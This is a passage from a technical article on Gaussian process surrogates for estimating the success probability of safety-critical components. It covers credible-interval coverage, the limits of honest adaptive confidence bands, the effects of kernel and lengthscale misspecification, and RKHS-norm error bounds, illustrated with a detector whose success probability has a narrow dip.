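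The theorem does not apply directly to intervals at single conditions, so Hadji and Szabó tested those by simulation. The true function had coefficients i^(−3/2)·cos(i), and they used ordinary GP software and 100 data sets per setting. In the regression runs, the noise had variance 0.5. In the pass-or-fail runs, each trial's success probability was the logistic transform of the same function. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the function's value at its maximum, x = 0.3188. The interval widths are averages on the latent scale.

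| Method | Regression, n = 100, 500, 1,000 | Width at n = 1,000 | Pass or fail, n = 100, 200, 500 | Width at n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, fitted lengthscale | 1%, 1%, 0% | 0.18 | 29%, 16%, 12% | 0.35 |
| Same, interval widened by a factor of log n | 96%, 98%, 100% | 1.25 | 98%, 98%, 100% | 2.17 |
| Same, fitted a multiplied by log n | 35%, 55%, 50% | 0.43 | 42%, 36%, 45% | 0.76 |
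| Matérn kernel, fitted smoothness | 12%, 35%, 51% | 0.34 | 32%, 27%, 42% | 0.62 |
| Very smooth Matérn kernel, fitted lengthscale | 8%, 30%, 47% | 0.26 | 30%, 32%, 35% | 0.48 |

The unmodified Gaussian kernel did better away from the maximum. In regression, its intervals contained the true value at x = 0.75 in 92% to 98% of runs, so checking only that point would have revealed little wrong. At x = 0.25, however, coverage fell from 84% to 57% as n grew. In the pass-or-fail runs, coverage at both points was between 85% and 92%.

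The maximum is an unusually hard test because the waves that make up this function line up there, at x = 1/π (about 0.318), and form a cusp, where the slope grows without limit near the peak. Any smoothing method would flatten the cusp. The simulation shows that fitting the lengthscale doesn't protect against this kind of error, even with several hundred trials on a single operating condition. But a rounded peak would be easier to cover, so the simulation doesn't show that a typical detector's intervals contain the true value only 12% of the time at its worst condition.

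Hadji and Szabó propose two repairs. The first is to widen the credible set, by a factor proportional to (log n)^(3/2) in their proof and by log n in their simulations. The second is to undersmooth, which means using a shorter lengthscale than the fitted one, by multiplying the fitted a by log n. They prove that if the resulting ball is also widened by a constant factor, its coverage tends to one for self-similar functions.

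Widening the interval works at the cusp but makes it harder for a component to pass. At n = 500, the widened interval has a half-width of 1.08 on the latent scale, so it must be centred on a success probability of 0.982 for its lower end to be at 0.95, compared with 0.958 for the unmodified interval. Many good components would fall short of 0.982. Undersmoothing requires only 0.965 but leaves coverage at the cusp below one half.

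At the largest regression sample, Matérn kernels did about as well as undersmoothing, with narrower intervals. They took 34 to 44 seconds for 1,000 regression observations instead of 11, but the extra time hardly matters next to the effort of running the trials. In the pass-or-fail runs, the differences between the two methods are mostly within the sampling error of 100 repetitions.

### Why no band is both honest and adaptive

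Choosing a better kernel cannot remove this trade-off entirely. A band is honest over a class of functions if its coverage is at least 95% for every function in the class. It is adaptive if it becomes as narrow as the true function's smoothness allows, without the engineers knowing that smoothness in advance. *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Low, 1997) showed that an interval for a probability density at a single point cannot be both honest and adaptive over the usual smoothness classes. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Genovese and Wasserman, 2008) extended the result to bands for regression curves.

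The argument needs only a few steps:

1. The engineers do not know the true function, so they require 95% coverage for every function in the class.
2. The class contains a smooth function and another that is identical except for a dip of depth h at x.
3. The dip is narrow or shallow enough that the two functions produce nearly the same data. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.
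4. If the function with the dip is true, the interval contains its value at x in at least 95% of campaigns. If the smooth function is true, the interval must still contain that lower value in at least 95% − δ of campaigns, because the data are nearly the same.
5. In at least 95% of those campaigns, it also contains the smooth function's own value. It therefore contains both values at least 90% − δ of the time, and whenever it does, its length is at least h.

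Suppose one detector passes 97% of trials everywhere and another has the narrow dip described earlier, 0.02 wide and falling to 0.30 at x = 0.62. Engineers run 50 trials at randomly chosen conditions. The outcome distributions differ by 0.67 × 0.01 = 0.0067 per trial on average, so δ is at most 1 − 0.9933⁵⁰ = 0.29. An honest interval at x = 0.62 must therefore contain both 0.30 and 0.97 in at least 61% of campaigns on the detector with no dip. Low also considers dips of intermediate depth and gets a sharper bound on the interval's expected length, which must be at least h(0.95 − δ/2), or 0.54 here.

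With 500 trials, this dip no longer forces the interval to be so wide, but a dip one tenth as wide does. To get a useful interval, engineers have to assume a limit on how abruptly p(x) can change, and that limit then determines the interval's width. If they assume only that the function has k derivatives, with a known bound on the last one, the expected width can shrink no faster than n^(−k/(2k+1)), even if the true function is infinitely smooth. Halving the width takes eight times as many trials for k = 1 and nearly six times as many for k = 2. Genovese and Wasserman show that, with normal noise and no smoothness assumption, the width of an honest band grows in proportion to √(log n).

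Genovese and Wasserman conclude that band widths are "essentially arbitrary" in practice, because they depend on smoothness assumptions that are loosely held and hard to check. They also explain that some methods offer a weaker guarantee, that coverage eventually reaches 95% for each fixed function, but this is of limited use because the number of trials needed depends on the unknown function.

The credible balls of a GP with a fitted lengthscale are not honest, meaning that they contain some true functions less often than their stated probability. This follows from Hadji and Szabó's proof that the balls shrink at nearly the best rate for the true function's smoothness, whatever that is. Measuring error by root mean square distance leaves some room for honest sets to adapt to the smoothness, but Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive Nonparametric Confidence Sets*, call such adaptation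 "necessarily limited in scope".

Knowing the shape of the function can help. Low points out that adaptive intervals exist for some classes of monotone functions. If a detector's success probability can only fall as fog thickens, for example, it cannot dip and then recover. Monotonicity is plausible for some conditions taken one at a time, but the runway detector study found several separate failure regions, which is a reason not to assume it by default.

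### Excluding the awkward functions

The other reply is to exclude functions whose roughness cannot be estimated from the data. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (Armstrong, 2018) analyses a version of *self-similarity*, a condition that compares the function with smoothed copies of itself. Suppose the function has smoothness γ and size B, where B is its steepest slope if γ = 1. Averaging it over a window of half-width h then causes an error of at most about B·h^γ. Self-similarity requires the largest error to be at least a fraction ε of this bound for every h below some starting value. Engineers can then measure the smoothing error with wide windows, where noise is low, and use it to bound the error with narrow ones.

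This restores adaptive bands, but Armstrong proves that any such band must be wider than the ideal by a factor proportional to ε^(−1/(2γ+1)), and that ε cannot be learned from the data. With γ = 1, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the factor by 2.15. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) proves that excluding functions that become negligible as n grows is not enough to adapt over a continuous range of smoothness levels, so some functions must be excluded permanently. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) shows that even with only two levels, the rough functions that are too close to the smooth ones must be excluded.

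A flat function with one isolated dip qualifies as self-similar only if the engineers choose a small enough ε. For the dip at x = 0.62, γ is 1 and the slope B is 0.67/0.01 = 67. A window of half-width h = 0.25 almost erases the dip, causing an error of 0.66, whereas B·h is 16.75. The ratio is 0.039, and it is larger for every narrower window, so the function is self-similar from that window down if ε is no greater than 0.039. An ε of 0.1 would exclude every triangular dip with a half-width below 0.026, including this one. In general, the required ε is roughly the dip's half-width divided by that of the starting window. To choose ε, the engineers must therefore assume how narrow the component's dips could be, although they hoped to learn this from the trials.

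A band of constant width is also wider than necessary where the function is flat. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands*, construct bands for probability densities that can be narrow where the density is smooth and wider near a kink. Requiring self-similarity on every subinterval would exclude any function with a flat piece, because smoothing a flat piece causes no error. Their weaker condition treats such pieces as infinitely smooth and admits a triangular peak. It should in principle also admit an isolated triangular dip, but the guarantee is asymptotic and still needs a bound on roughness chosen in advance.

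*The polished-tail condition* is weaker than self-similarity and uses the wave coefficients. For constants L and ρ and every large enough N, it requires

f_N² + f_(N+1)² + … ≤ L · (f_N² + … + f_(ρN)²).

The coefficients just above any frequency must hold at least a fixed share of the energy in all the coefficients above it, so that a function cannot look smooth up to some frequency and then turn rough. For the dip in p(x), expanded in a cosine basis with ρ = 2 and L = 6, this condition holds from about the tenth coefficient onwards, because a narrow dip spreads its energy almost evenly over the low frequencies.

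Sniekers and van der Vaart (2015), in *Adaptive Bayesian credible sets in regression with a Gaussian process prior*, prove that suitably widened credible balls are honest over polished-tail functions. The result covers GP priors with a fitted overall scale and variances that fall polynomially with frequency, such as Brownian motion. They also show that functions drawn from the prior satisfy a self-similarity condition, and hence the polished-tail condition, with probability one. The condition is therefore mild for someone who already trusts the prior, but this gives no independent evidence that a detector satisfies it.

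Even when the condition holds, we can learn little about the dip from these balls. The root mean square difference between the curve with the dip and a flat line at 0.97 is only 0.055. A ball of radius 0.06 around the flat line would therefore contain the true curve and count as a success, although the detector fails 70% of the time at x = 0.62. For intervals at single conditions, Sniekers and van der Vaart guarantee coverage only at a chosen fraction of the tested conditions. If that fraction is 98%, the intervals could miss the true curve throughout the dip without violating the guarantee.

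Genovese and Wasserman let the band cover a simplified version of the true function instead of the function itself. The functions that prevent adaptation are close to smooth ones "except for isolated, spiky features", and the simplified version removes those features. This restores adaptive bands for someone interested in the main shape of a curve. It does not suit a safety test, because the simplified function may leave out the dip where the component fails.

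## What a wrong kernel or lengthscale does to the reported uncertainty

A GP surrogate's reported uncertainty depends on its kernel, and an unsuitable kernel can make that uncertainty far too small. Engineers may choose the wrong smoothness class, for example by using the Gaussian kernel for a function with kinks. They may choose a suitable class but the wrong lengthscale ℓ or scale s (the prior standard deviation). They may also use a stationary kernel, which has the same lengthscale everywhere, for a component whose success probability is flat in one part of the space and changes abruptly in another.

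### How improbable the dip is under each kernel

Take the detector with the narrow dip at x = 0.62. A success probability of 0.97 corresponds to f = 3.48 under the logistic link, and 0.30 corresponds to f = −0.85, so f falls by 4.32 within a distance of 0.01. Suppose the engineers use s = 2 and ℓ = 0.2, which would suit a function that changes gradually over the range. Before any trials, the change in f between two conditions a distance h apart has variance

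2s²(1 − ρ(h)),

where ρ(h) is the kernel's correlation at that distance. For the Gaussian kernel, ρ(0.01) = exp(−0.01²/(2 × 0.2²)) = 0.99875. The standard deviation of the change is then 0.10, so the dip is a change of 43 standard deviations. For the Matérn-1/2 kernel, ρ(0.01) = exp(−0.05) = 0.951, the standard deviation is 0.62, and the dip is a change of 7 standard deviations. Even that should occur less than once in a hundred billion draws.

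The effect on the reported uncertainty is easiest to see in an idealised case. Suppose the engineers know f exactly at x = 0.60 and x = 0.64, on either side of the dip, and the prior mean of f is 3.48. The table includes two Matérn kernels of intermediate smoothness. Curves drawn with Matérn-1/2 are not differentiable anywhere, those with Matérn-3/2 are differentiable once, and those with Matérn-5/2 are differentiable twice.

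| Kernel | Size of the dip in prior standard deviations | Reported standard deviation of f at 0.62 | 95% interval for p(0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn-1/2 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Matérn-3/2 | 26 | 0.10 | 0.963 to 0.975 |
| Matérn-5/2 | 34 | 0.041 | 0.968 to 0.972 |
| Gaussian | 43 | 0.014 | 0.969 to 0.971 |

The true value is 0.30, which is outside all four intervals. Only the Matérn-1/2 interval extends below 0.95, so the engineers would accept x = 0.62 based on any of the other three. Noise in pass-or-fail trials would widen all four intervals.

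The lengthscale ℓ would have to be about 0.0075 for the dip to be a change of only two standard deviations under the Gaussian kernel. No single lengthscale suits both the dip and the flat 98% of the range. At 0.0075, conditions 0.02 apart have a correlation of only 0.03, so the engineers could learn almost nothing about a condition in the flat part from trials at neighbouring conditions.

### The Gaussian kernel in untested regions

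Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, prove that the Gaussian kernel can produce tiny variances even far from any data. Suppose f is observed exactly at any n distinct points in an interval from a to b, and the prior variance is 1. The posterior variance everywhere in that interval is then at most

2 · (√2(b − a)/ℓ)^(2n) / n!.

The bound does not depend on where the points are. With ℓ = 0.2 and a range from 0 to 1, it is 2 · 50ⁿ/n!, which is useless for small n but falls to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at n = 150. Even if all 150 observations lay between 0 and 0.1, the reported standard deviation of f at x = 1, at least 4.5 lengthscales from the nearest observation, would be at most about 0.0003 with s = 2.

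A similar bound holds in several dimensions if the conditions include a grid. Karvonen and Oates illustrate this on a square where both coordinates run from −2 to 2, with observations only in the corner where both are between 1 and 2. With two Matérn kernels, the variance rises quickly outside that corner. With the Gaussian kernel, it stays close to zero throughout the neighbouring square where both coordinates are between 0 and 1.

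Another theorem by Karvonen and Oates allows normally distributed noise. If the tested conditions gradually fill even one small region, the variance tends to zero on every bounded region. The theorem gives no rate, and they say that the Gaussian kernel is far less dangerous with noisy data than with exact data. In two or more dimensions, the variance also may not tend to zero everywhere. For example, if engineers vary the distance but run every trial at one fog density, the tested conditions lie on a line, and the variance at any condition off that line stays above a positive limit.

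The theorem does not cover pass-or-fail data. But with a logistic link, Laplace's approximation treats m trials at a condition like one normal observation with noise variance 1/(m·p(1 − p)), where p is the estimated success probability, so the surrogate's variance should shrink in the same way as long as the estimates stay away from 0 and 1.

The variance is tiny because curves drawn with the Gaussian kernel are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere, so the tiny variance is correct under the assumption that f is analytic. But the function with the dip is not analytic, because an analytic function that equals 0.97 from x = 0 to x = 0.61 must equal 0.97 everywhere. Under this kernel, flat results in one region therefore count as evidence against a dip in any other.

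Proving that a function is infinitely differentiable does not justify the assumption, because such a function need not be analytic. Bortolussi and colleagues showed that satisfaction functions are infinitely differentiable for certain random models. But the function equal to exp(−1/(1 − x²)) for x between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere, also has derivatives of every order, yet it is a single bump on a flat line.

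Matérn kernels behave differently. Let δ be the distance from x to the nearest tested condition, and let ν be the kernel's smoothness (1/2, 3/2 or 5/2 in the table). Karvonen and Oates prove that, for δ up to 1, the posterior variance is at least

C · δ^(2ν)

for some constant C > 0 that depends on neither the noise nor the locations of the trials. The variance at x can approach zero only if engineers test conditions ever closer to x. The protection is weaker for smoother kernels, though. Halving δ divides the lower limit on the standard deviation by 1.4 for Matérn-1/2, but by 2.8 for Matérn-3/2 and 5.7 for Matérn-5/2.

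Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn-3/2 or Matérn-5/2 as a default when engineers have no real prior information. They recommend the Gaussian kernel only when there are compelling reasons to believe that the function is extremely smooth, though they grant that this kernel often works. The argument for changing the default is strong, because doing so has little downside and removes false certainty about large untested regions. The change helps much less with narrow dips between tested conditions. In the table above, engineers using either recommended kernel would still have accepted x = 0.62.

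Refitting the lengthscale ℓ does not stop a Gaussian kernel's variance from shrinking in places the engineers never tested. Karvonen and Oates show that if ℓ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the data accumulate, the variance where the engineers test falls at a modest rate, such as 1/n², but it falls at least as fast in the untested places. With a Matérn kernel, the variance falls at such a rate only where the tested conditions become dense. Refitting the kernel's scale parameter does not help either, because it multiplies the variance by the same factor everywhere.

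### How the data choose a lengthscale

For n exact observations y and a prior mean of zero, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which engineers usually maximise to fit ℓ, is

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term of the log marginal likelihood penalises kernels that fit the observed values poorly, and the second penalises flexible kernels, which spread their probability over many possible data sets. For pass-or-fail outcomes, software has to approximate the marginal likelihood.

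Leave-one-out cross-validation instead predicts each observation from all the others. If the prediction for yᵢ has mean μᵢ and variance Vᵢ, it chooses the lengthscale that minimises the sum of

(yᵢ − μᵢ)²/Vᵢ + log Vᵢ.

This penalises both large errors relative to the stated variance and large variances.

Both methods add up evidence over all the tested conditions, so a small region has little effect on the total. Suppose the engineers spread 500 trials evenly over the range and get 4 failures among the 10 trials in the dip and 15 among the other 490, which is about what they should expect. A single success probability for the whole range can crudely represent a long lengthscale, and a separate probability for each block of 10 trials can represent a short one. If each probability has a uniform prior and the 15 failures fall in different blocks, using separate probabilities raises the log marginal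 likelihood by 6 in the dip but lowers it by 81 elsewhere. The single probability therefore has the higher marginal likelihood, and its estimate in the dip is 0.96.

The result depends on the prior. If each probability has a beta prior with parameters 9.7 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.97, the two models have almost the same marginal likelihood. Using a separate probability for each block would reveal the dip, but each of the other blocks would have only its own 10 trials as evidence. Ten passes in ten trials give a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.74, so the engineers could not show that any block meets the requirement.

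Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* that the marginal likelihood does not indicate whether the kernel is suitable. Maximising it finds the best lengthscale for a Gaussian kernel even if the true function has jumps. The search can also stop at a poor local optimum. In one of their benchmarks, the default settings of the GPyTorch package often produced a surrogate that predicted little more than the average of the data. Starting the search from 16 different values and using a better-behaved parametrisation avoided this.

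Cross-validation was not a safe alternative. Johnson and colleagues compared methods on regression problems with 4 to 80 inputs, using either 5 or 20 observations per input. With 5 observations per input, leave-one-out fitting gave the worst uncertainty estimates on all but one problem because its intervals were too narrow. With 20, it was sometimes the best method.

In regression, the model with the highest marginal likelihood on the training data also had the best or nearly the best test performance, so it is reasonable to fit several kernels and compare their marginal likelihoods. This pattern did not hold reliably on four classification problems. On a data set of steel plate faults, the Matérn-1/2 kernel had the worst training likelihood of the GP models, but its predicted probabilities were the best calibrated and its accuracy was the highest by a small margin. Pass-or-fail testing is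 closer to classification than to regression, so training likelihood alone is not a sufficient basis for choosing a kernel.

A fitted lengthscale can also keep growing as observations are added. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, studied exact observations of a fixed function of one variable. If the function is bandlimited, meaning that it contains no waves above some frequency, the lengthscales chosen by maximum likelihood and by leave-one-out cross-validation both eventually exceed a constant times √(log n), where n is the number of observations. The lengthscales also grow without limit, but more slowly, for other functions that are smoother than the Gaussian kernel implies at any lengthscale.

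A long lengthscale is reasonable for a function that is that smooth everywhere. However, the result holds wherever the observations lie, even if they are all in one small part of the range. The lengthscale estimates depend only on the observed values, so they would also grow for a function that matches a bandlimited one where the engineers test but drops sharply elsewhere. The surrogate would then report even less uncertainty about the drop.

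The growth is very slow. Going from 100 to 10,000 observations raises √(log n) by 41%, and Pramanick and Karvonen could not demonstrate the growth numerically. In experiments with up to 100 observations of less smooth functions, both estimates settled near the value the theory suggests. With a few hundred noisy trials, the growth is probably less dangerous than a poor optimum or a region that needs its own lengthscale.

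### How wrong a fitted scale can be

Fitting the scale s gives some protection against a kernel of the wrong smoothness. For N exact observations y, measured from the prior mean, the maximum likelihood estimate is

s² = yᵀR⁻¹y / N,

where R is the table of correlations between the tested conditions. If neighbouring values differ more than the kernel allows for, the estimate rises and every interval widens.

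In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) proved that, with this estimate and a Matérn-type kernel, the ratio of the true error to the reported standard deviation grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. For functions rougher than the kernel assumes, the proof requires evenly spread observations and some further conditions on the function.

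With a fixed scale, the ratio could grow as fast as N^((α − β)/d), where α and β measure the smoothness of the kernel and the function. For a Matérn-5/2 kernel in one dimension, α is 3, so if β is 1, the bound is N². At N = 100, that is 10,000 instead of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Even an interval that is too narrow by a factor of 10 would be useless, but these factors are upper limits, and the paper's limited numerical evidence suggests that the actual overconfidence is milder. For sufficiently smooth functions, the intervals become too wide instead. The analysis assumes that only the scale is fitted and that the observations have no noise.

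Estimating a single scale s also averages surprises over the whole range. Suppose the engineers use the Matérn-1/2 kernel with ℓ = 0.2, set the prior mean to 3.48, and know f exactly at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. One of these 101 conditions is the bottom of the dip. The large surprise there and the lack of surprise over most of the range average out to an estimate of s = 1.92, close to the 2 they had assumed. If they instead observe f at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99, every value is 3.48, because the dip lies between 0.61 and 0.63. The estimate of s is then zero, and so is the surrogate's reported uncertainty everywhere.

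### When the mean is right but the variance is wrong

A surrogate with the wrong kernel can still make good predictions. Wynne, Briol and Girolami (2020), in *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness*, proved that the posterior mean converges to the true function even if the kernel is too smooth or too rough. They assume Matérn-type kernels, fitted parameters that stay within fixed limits, and tested conditions that cover the space evenly. With exact observations, the largest error over all conditions converges to zero.

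With normal noise, the theorem is most useful for the root mean square error over the whole space. If the function has kinks, like the one with the dip, and the kernel is Matérn-5/2, the bound on this error falls like n^(−1/6), where n is the number of trials. With a kernel of the best smoothness, it falls like n^(−1/3). Halving the bound therefore takes 64 times as many trials with the Matérn-5/2 kernel, instead of 8. Even when the root mean square error is small, the error in a narrow dip can be large.

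The need for even coverage conflicts with active sampling, which usually concentrates trials near suspected failures. When the kernel is too smooth, the bound for exact observations is multiplied by a power of the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest spacing. In the example of the kinked function and the Matérn-5/2 kernel, that power is 2, so a ratio ten times as large makes the bound a hundred times as large. Wynne and colleagues therefore recommend spreading conditions evenly when the function may be less smooth than assumed.

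Accurate predictions don't show that s or the reported variance is right. With exact observations and a fixed prior mean, multiplying s by 10 multiplies every reported standard deviation by 10 but leaves the predicted mean unchanged.

It may not be possible to get both the predictions and the intervals right. Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, considered a fixed function that is typically smoother than curves drawn from the prior, and fitted the scale by maximum likelihood. With noisy data, the engineer must also choose the assumed ratio of noise variance to prior variance. Wang proved that, for every choice of this ratio, either the predictions converge more slowly than the best possible rate or the intervals are unreliable.

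### Letting the lengthscale vary

A nonstationary kernel allows a different lengthscale in each part of the space. With ℓ = 0.0075 around x = 0.62 and 0.2 elsewhere, the dip would be ordinary under the prior, and observations in the flat part could still inform estimates at other conditions there. Simple examples from Johnson and colleagues show the need for something like this. Given 20 noise-free observations of functions of one variable, their GPs with a smooth stationary kernel failed to capture jumps and changes in how quickly a function varied.

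It is hard to know where to shorten the lengthscale. Physical knowledge can help, for example if engineers know that a camera's contrast collapses above a certain fog density. Without such knowledge, they have to fit the varying lengthscale to the trials, and they cannot tell from trials far from the dip that the lengthscale should be short at the dip. Karvonen and Oates mention varying the lengthscale as a remedy but warn that nonstationary models bring many complications.

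A deep GP uses the output of one GP as the input of another. The first GP can stretch some parts of the range and compress others, so that a stationary kernel suits the result. For the dip to be a change of two standard deviations under a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.2, the first GP would have to stretch it by a factor of about 26. Learning to stretch it that much also takes trials in the dip.

Deep kernel learning uses a neural network to do the stretching. Karvonen and Oates point out that composing analytic functions gives another analytic function, so a Gaussian kernel applied to the output of a network with analytic activation functions may have the same problem as before. They suggest avoiding such activations, though they inferred this from their theory and did not test it. Johnson and colleagues add that learned kernels still depend on the criterion used to train them, usually the marginal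 likelihood. For Gaussian kernels, that criterion tends to become easier to optimise with more data, but they caution that this finding does not readily carry over to deep kernels.

Engineers can also average over lengthscales instead of choosing one. They put a prior on ℓ, update it with the data, and weight each lengthscale's predictions by its posterior probability. This widens the intervals when several lengthscales remain plausible, as they often do after a few trials. Pramanick and Karvonen note that this averaging is often intractable, both computationally and theoretically. It also doesn't correct a wrong smoothness class, since Hadji and Szabó's negative result for the Gaussian kernel still holds when the lengthscale has its own prior.

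Even when the engineers average over stationary kernels, each curve in the prior has a single lengthscale. Suppose they allow only ℓ = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.0075, use the Gaussian kernel with s = 2, and again know f exactly at 0.60 and 0.64. The averaged 95% interval for p(0.62) extends below 0.95 only if the short lengthscale keeps at least 6% of the posterior weight. Consistent results across the flat part of the range push that weight towards zero, even if the engineers have never tested the dip.

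## Error bounds for a fixed unknown function and the norm they require

Averaging over kernels still treats the success function as a draw from a distribution. But a component under test has only one success function, and only the trial outcomes vary between test campaigns. Error bounds for this case come from research on bandit problems, in which an algorithm looks for the maximum of an unknown function by running noisy trials. The bounds use the formulas for the GP's posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) without assuming that the function came from the GP. They instead assume a known limit B on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of its size.

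The bounds require each observation to equal the function plus noise with mean zero. Test results coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure meet this requirement because their mean at x is p(x). Engineers can therefore fit an ordinary GP to the 1s and 0s without a link function. In this section, f(x) is p(x) minus a constant baseline of 0.97, and the kernel has k(x, x) = 1.

### The RKHS norm

Every kernel defines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The space contains all weighted sums of kernel bumps,

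f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, zᵢ),

for any centres zᵢ, together with the limits of such sums. The norm of a sum is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Sharp changes over a short distance require large weights of opposite sign, which make the norm large. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, express this as a limit on how much f can change between two conditions:

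|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(x, x′)).

The square root is the prior standard deviation of that change, so a function that changes by 43 prior standard deviations between two conditions has a norm of at least 43.

Stationary kernels have a second formula, based on waves. Let f̂(ω) be the Fourier transform of f, which gives the strength of the wave with frequency ω, and let k̂(ω) be the Fourier transform of the kernel. Then

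‖f‖² = (2π)^(−d) ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω.

For a function on a bounded range, the norm is the smallest value this formula gives across all extensions of the function to the whole space. k̂(ω) falls as the frequency ω rises, so fast waves add more to the norm than slow ones of equal strength. With ℓ = 0.2, a wave that repeats every 0.04 counts about 990 times as much as a very slow wave under the Matérn-1/2 kernel, and about 10²¹⁴ times as much under the Gaussian kernel.

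In one dimension, the Matérn-1/2 norm has a simple form:

‖f‖² = ½ (ℓ ∫ f′(x)² dx + (1/ℓ) ∫ f(x)² dx).

This gives a norm of 3.0 for the detector with the narrow dip at x = 0.62. A dip of the same depth that is 25 times as wide has a norm of 0.74. A narrow triangular dip of depth h and half-width w has a norm of about h√(ℓ/w). Two separate dips like the one at 0.62 together have a norm of 4.2, so a limit on the norm restricts how narrow the dips can be and how many there can be.

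The function with the dip has kinks, so its norm is infinite under the Matérn-3/2, Matérn-5/2 and Gaussian kernels. No value of B is large enough, and the bounds do not apply. Curves drawn from a GP with one of the usual kernels also have infinite norm in that kernel's own RKHS, with probability one, so assuming a finite norm is different from assuming that the function was drawn from the GP prior.

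### Splitting the error in two

Let λ be the noise variance that engineers enter in the GP formulas. It need not equal the true noise variance, and it acts as a smoothing parameter, often called the regularisation. Write the posterior mean as μ(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ, with weights w = (K + λI)⁻¹kₙ(x). Since yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise, the error is

μ(x) − f(x) = [Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) − f(x)] + Σ wᵢεᵢ.

The bracket is the smoothing bias, which would remain without any noise. The last sum is the effect of the noise. The posterior variance limits both, because the formula for it can be rewritten as

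σ²(x) = ‖k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ)‖² + λ Σ wᵢ².

The norm on the right is the largest bias possible for any function of norm 1. For a function of norm at most B, the bias is therefore at most Bσ(x). The formula also shows that Σ wᵢ² is at most σ²(x)/λ. If the noise has standard deviation at most R and the weights are fixed, the noise part has standard deviation at most Rσ(x)/√λ. Adding the two parts gives a band of the form

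|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x),

where β is B plus a noise term.

The bias part alone can make the band very wide. Suppose the kernel is Matérn-1/2 with ℓ = 0.2, and the engineers know that p is exactly 0.97 at x = 0.60 and x = 0.64. Then σ(0.62) is 0.316. With B = 3, the band at 0.62 is 0.97 ± 0.95, which contains the true value of 0.30. With B = 2, the band's lower end is 0.34, so it excludes the true value.

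To get a half-width of 0.02 everywhere with B = 3, the engineers would need exact values at about 56,000 evenly spaced conditions. A norm of 3 allows a deep dip 0.02 wide, but it also allows a dip 0.02 deep that is less than a thousandth as wide, and the band must cover both.

### Why the bound survives active sampling

If engineers choose all the conditions in advance, the weights are fixed and standard inequalities bound the noise part. With active sampling, earlier outcomes influence where the later trials take place, so the weights depend on the noise. The proof for this case needs the noise to be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that given everything observed so far, including the choice of the next condition,

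E[exp(cε)] ≤ exp(c²R²/2) for every number c.

This implies that the noise has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The proof has four steps.

1. For any fixed function g, consider the quantity exp(Σ εᵢg(xᵢ) − ½R² Σ g(xᵢ)²). It starts at 1, and no trial can raise its expected value, whichever condition the engineers choose. It behaves like the capital of a gambler in a game with no favourable bets, where choosing the next table in the light of past results does not help.
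2. Average this quantity over functions g drawn from a GP with kernel k/(λR²). The average has the same property. It also has a formula, exp(εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε / 2R²) / √det(I + K/λ), where ε is the list of noise values.
3. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and cannot rise in expectation has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.
4. The noise part of the error is at most σ(x)/√λ times the square root of εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε, so step 3 bounds it at every condition and after every trial.

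With probability at least 1 − δ, the band therefore holds for all x and after any number of trials, with

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, give a short proof of the underlying inequality and trace it to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. The inequality holds for any λ above zero fixed in advance. The runway detector study assumed no noise, which corresponds to λ = 0, where the noise term has no finite value.

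Two published versions of this formula contain mistakes. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) omits the square root on the determinant, which makes the band wider than necessary but still valid. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) omits the factor 1/√λ from a similar theorem, although the factor appears in the proof. This makes the band too narrow when λ is below 1.

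The form in Chowdhury and Gopalan is the better-known one:

β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The maximum information gain, γ, is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/λ) over all choices of the same number of conditions. Under the GP model, ½ ln det(I + K/λ) measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty about the function. Repeating a trial at one condition raises it slowly, and testing a new, distant condition raises it more. Using the maximum lets engineers compute β before testing, but the resulting band is at least as wide as one based on the conditions actually tested. This version needs λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of trials.

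Because the band holds simultaneously for every number of trials, engineers can look at the results after each trial and stop whenever they like. But the proof no longer applies if they reuse scenes or random seeds. After a failure in a difficult scene, another trial in the same scene is more likely to fail, so its noise no longer has mean zero given the past trials.

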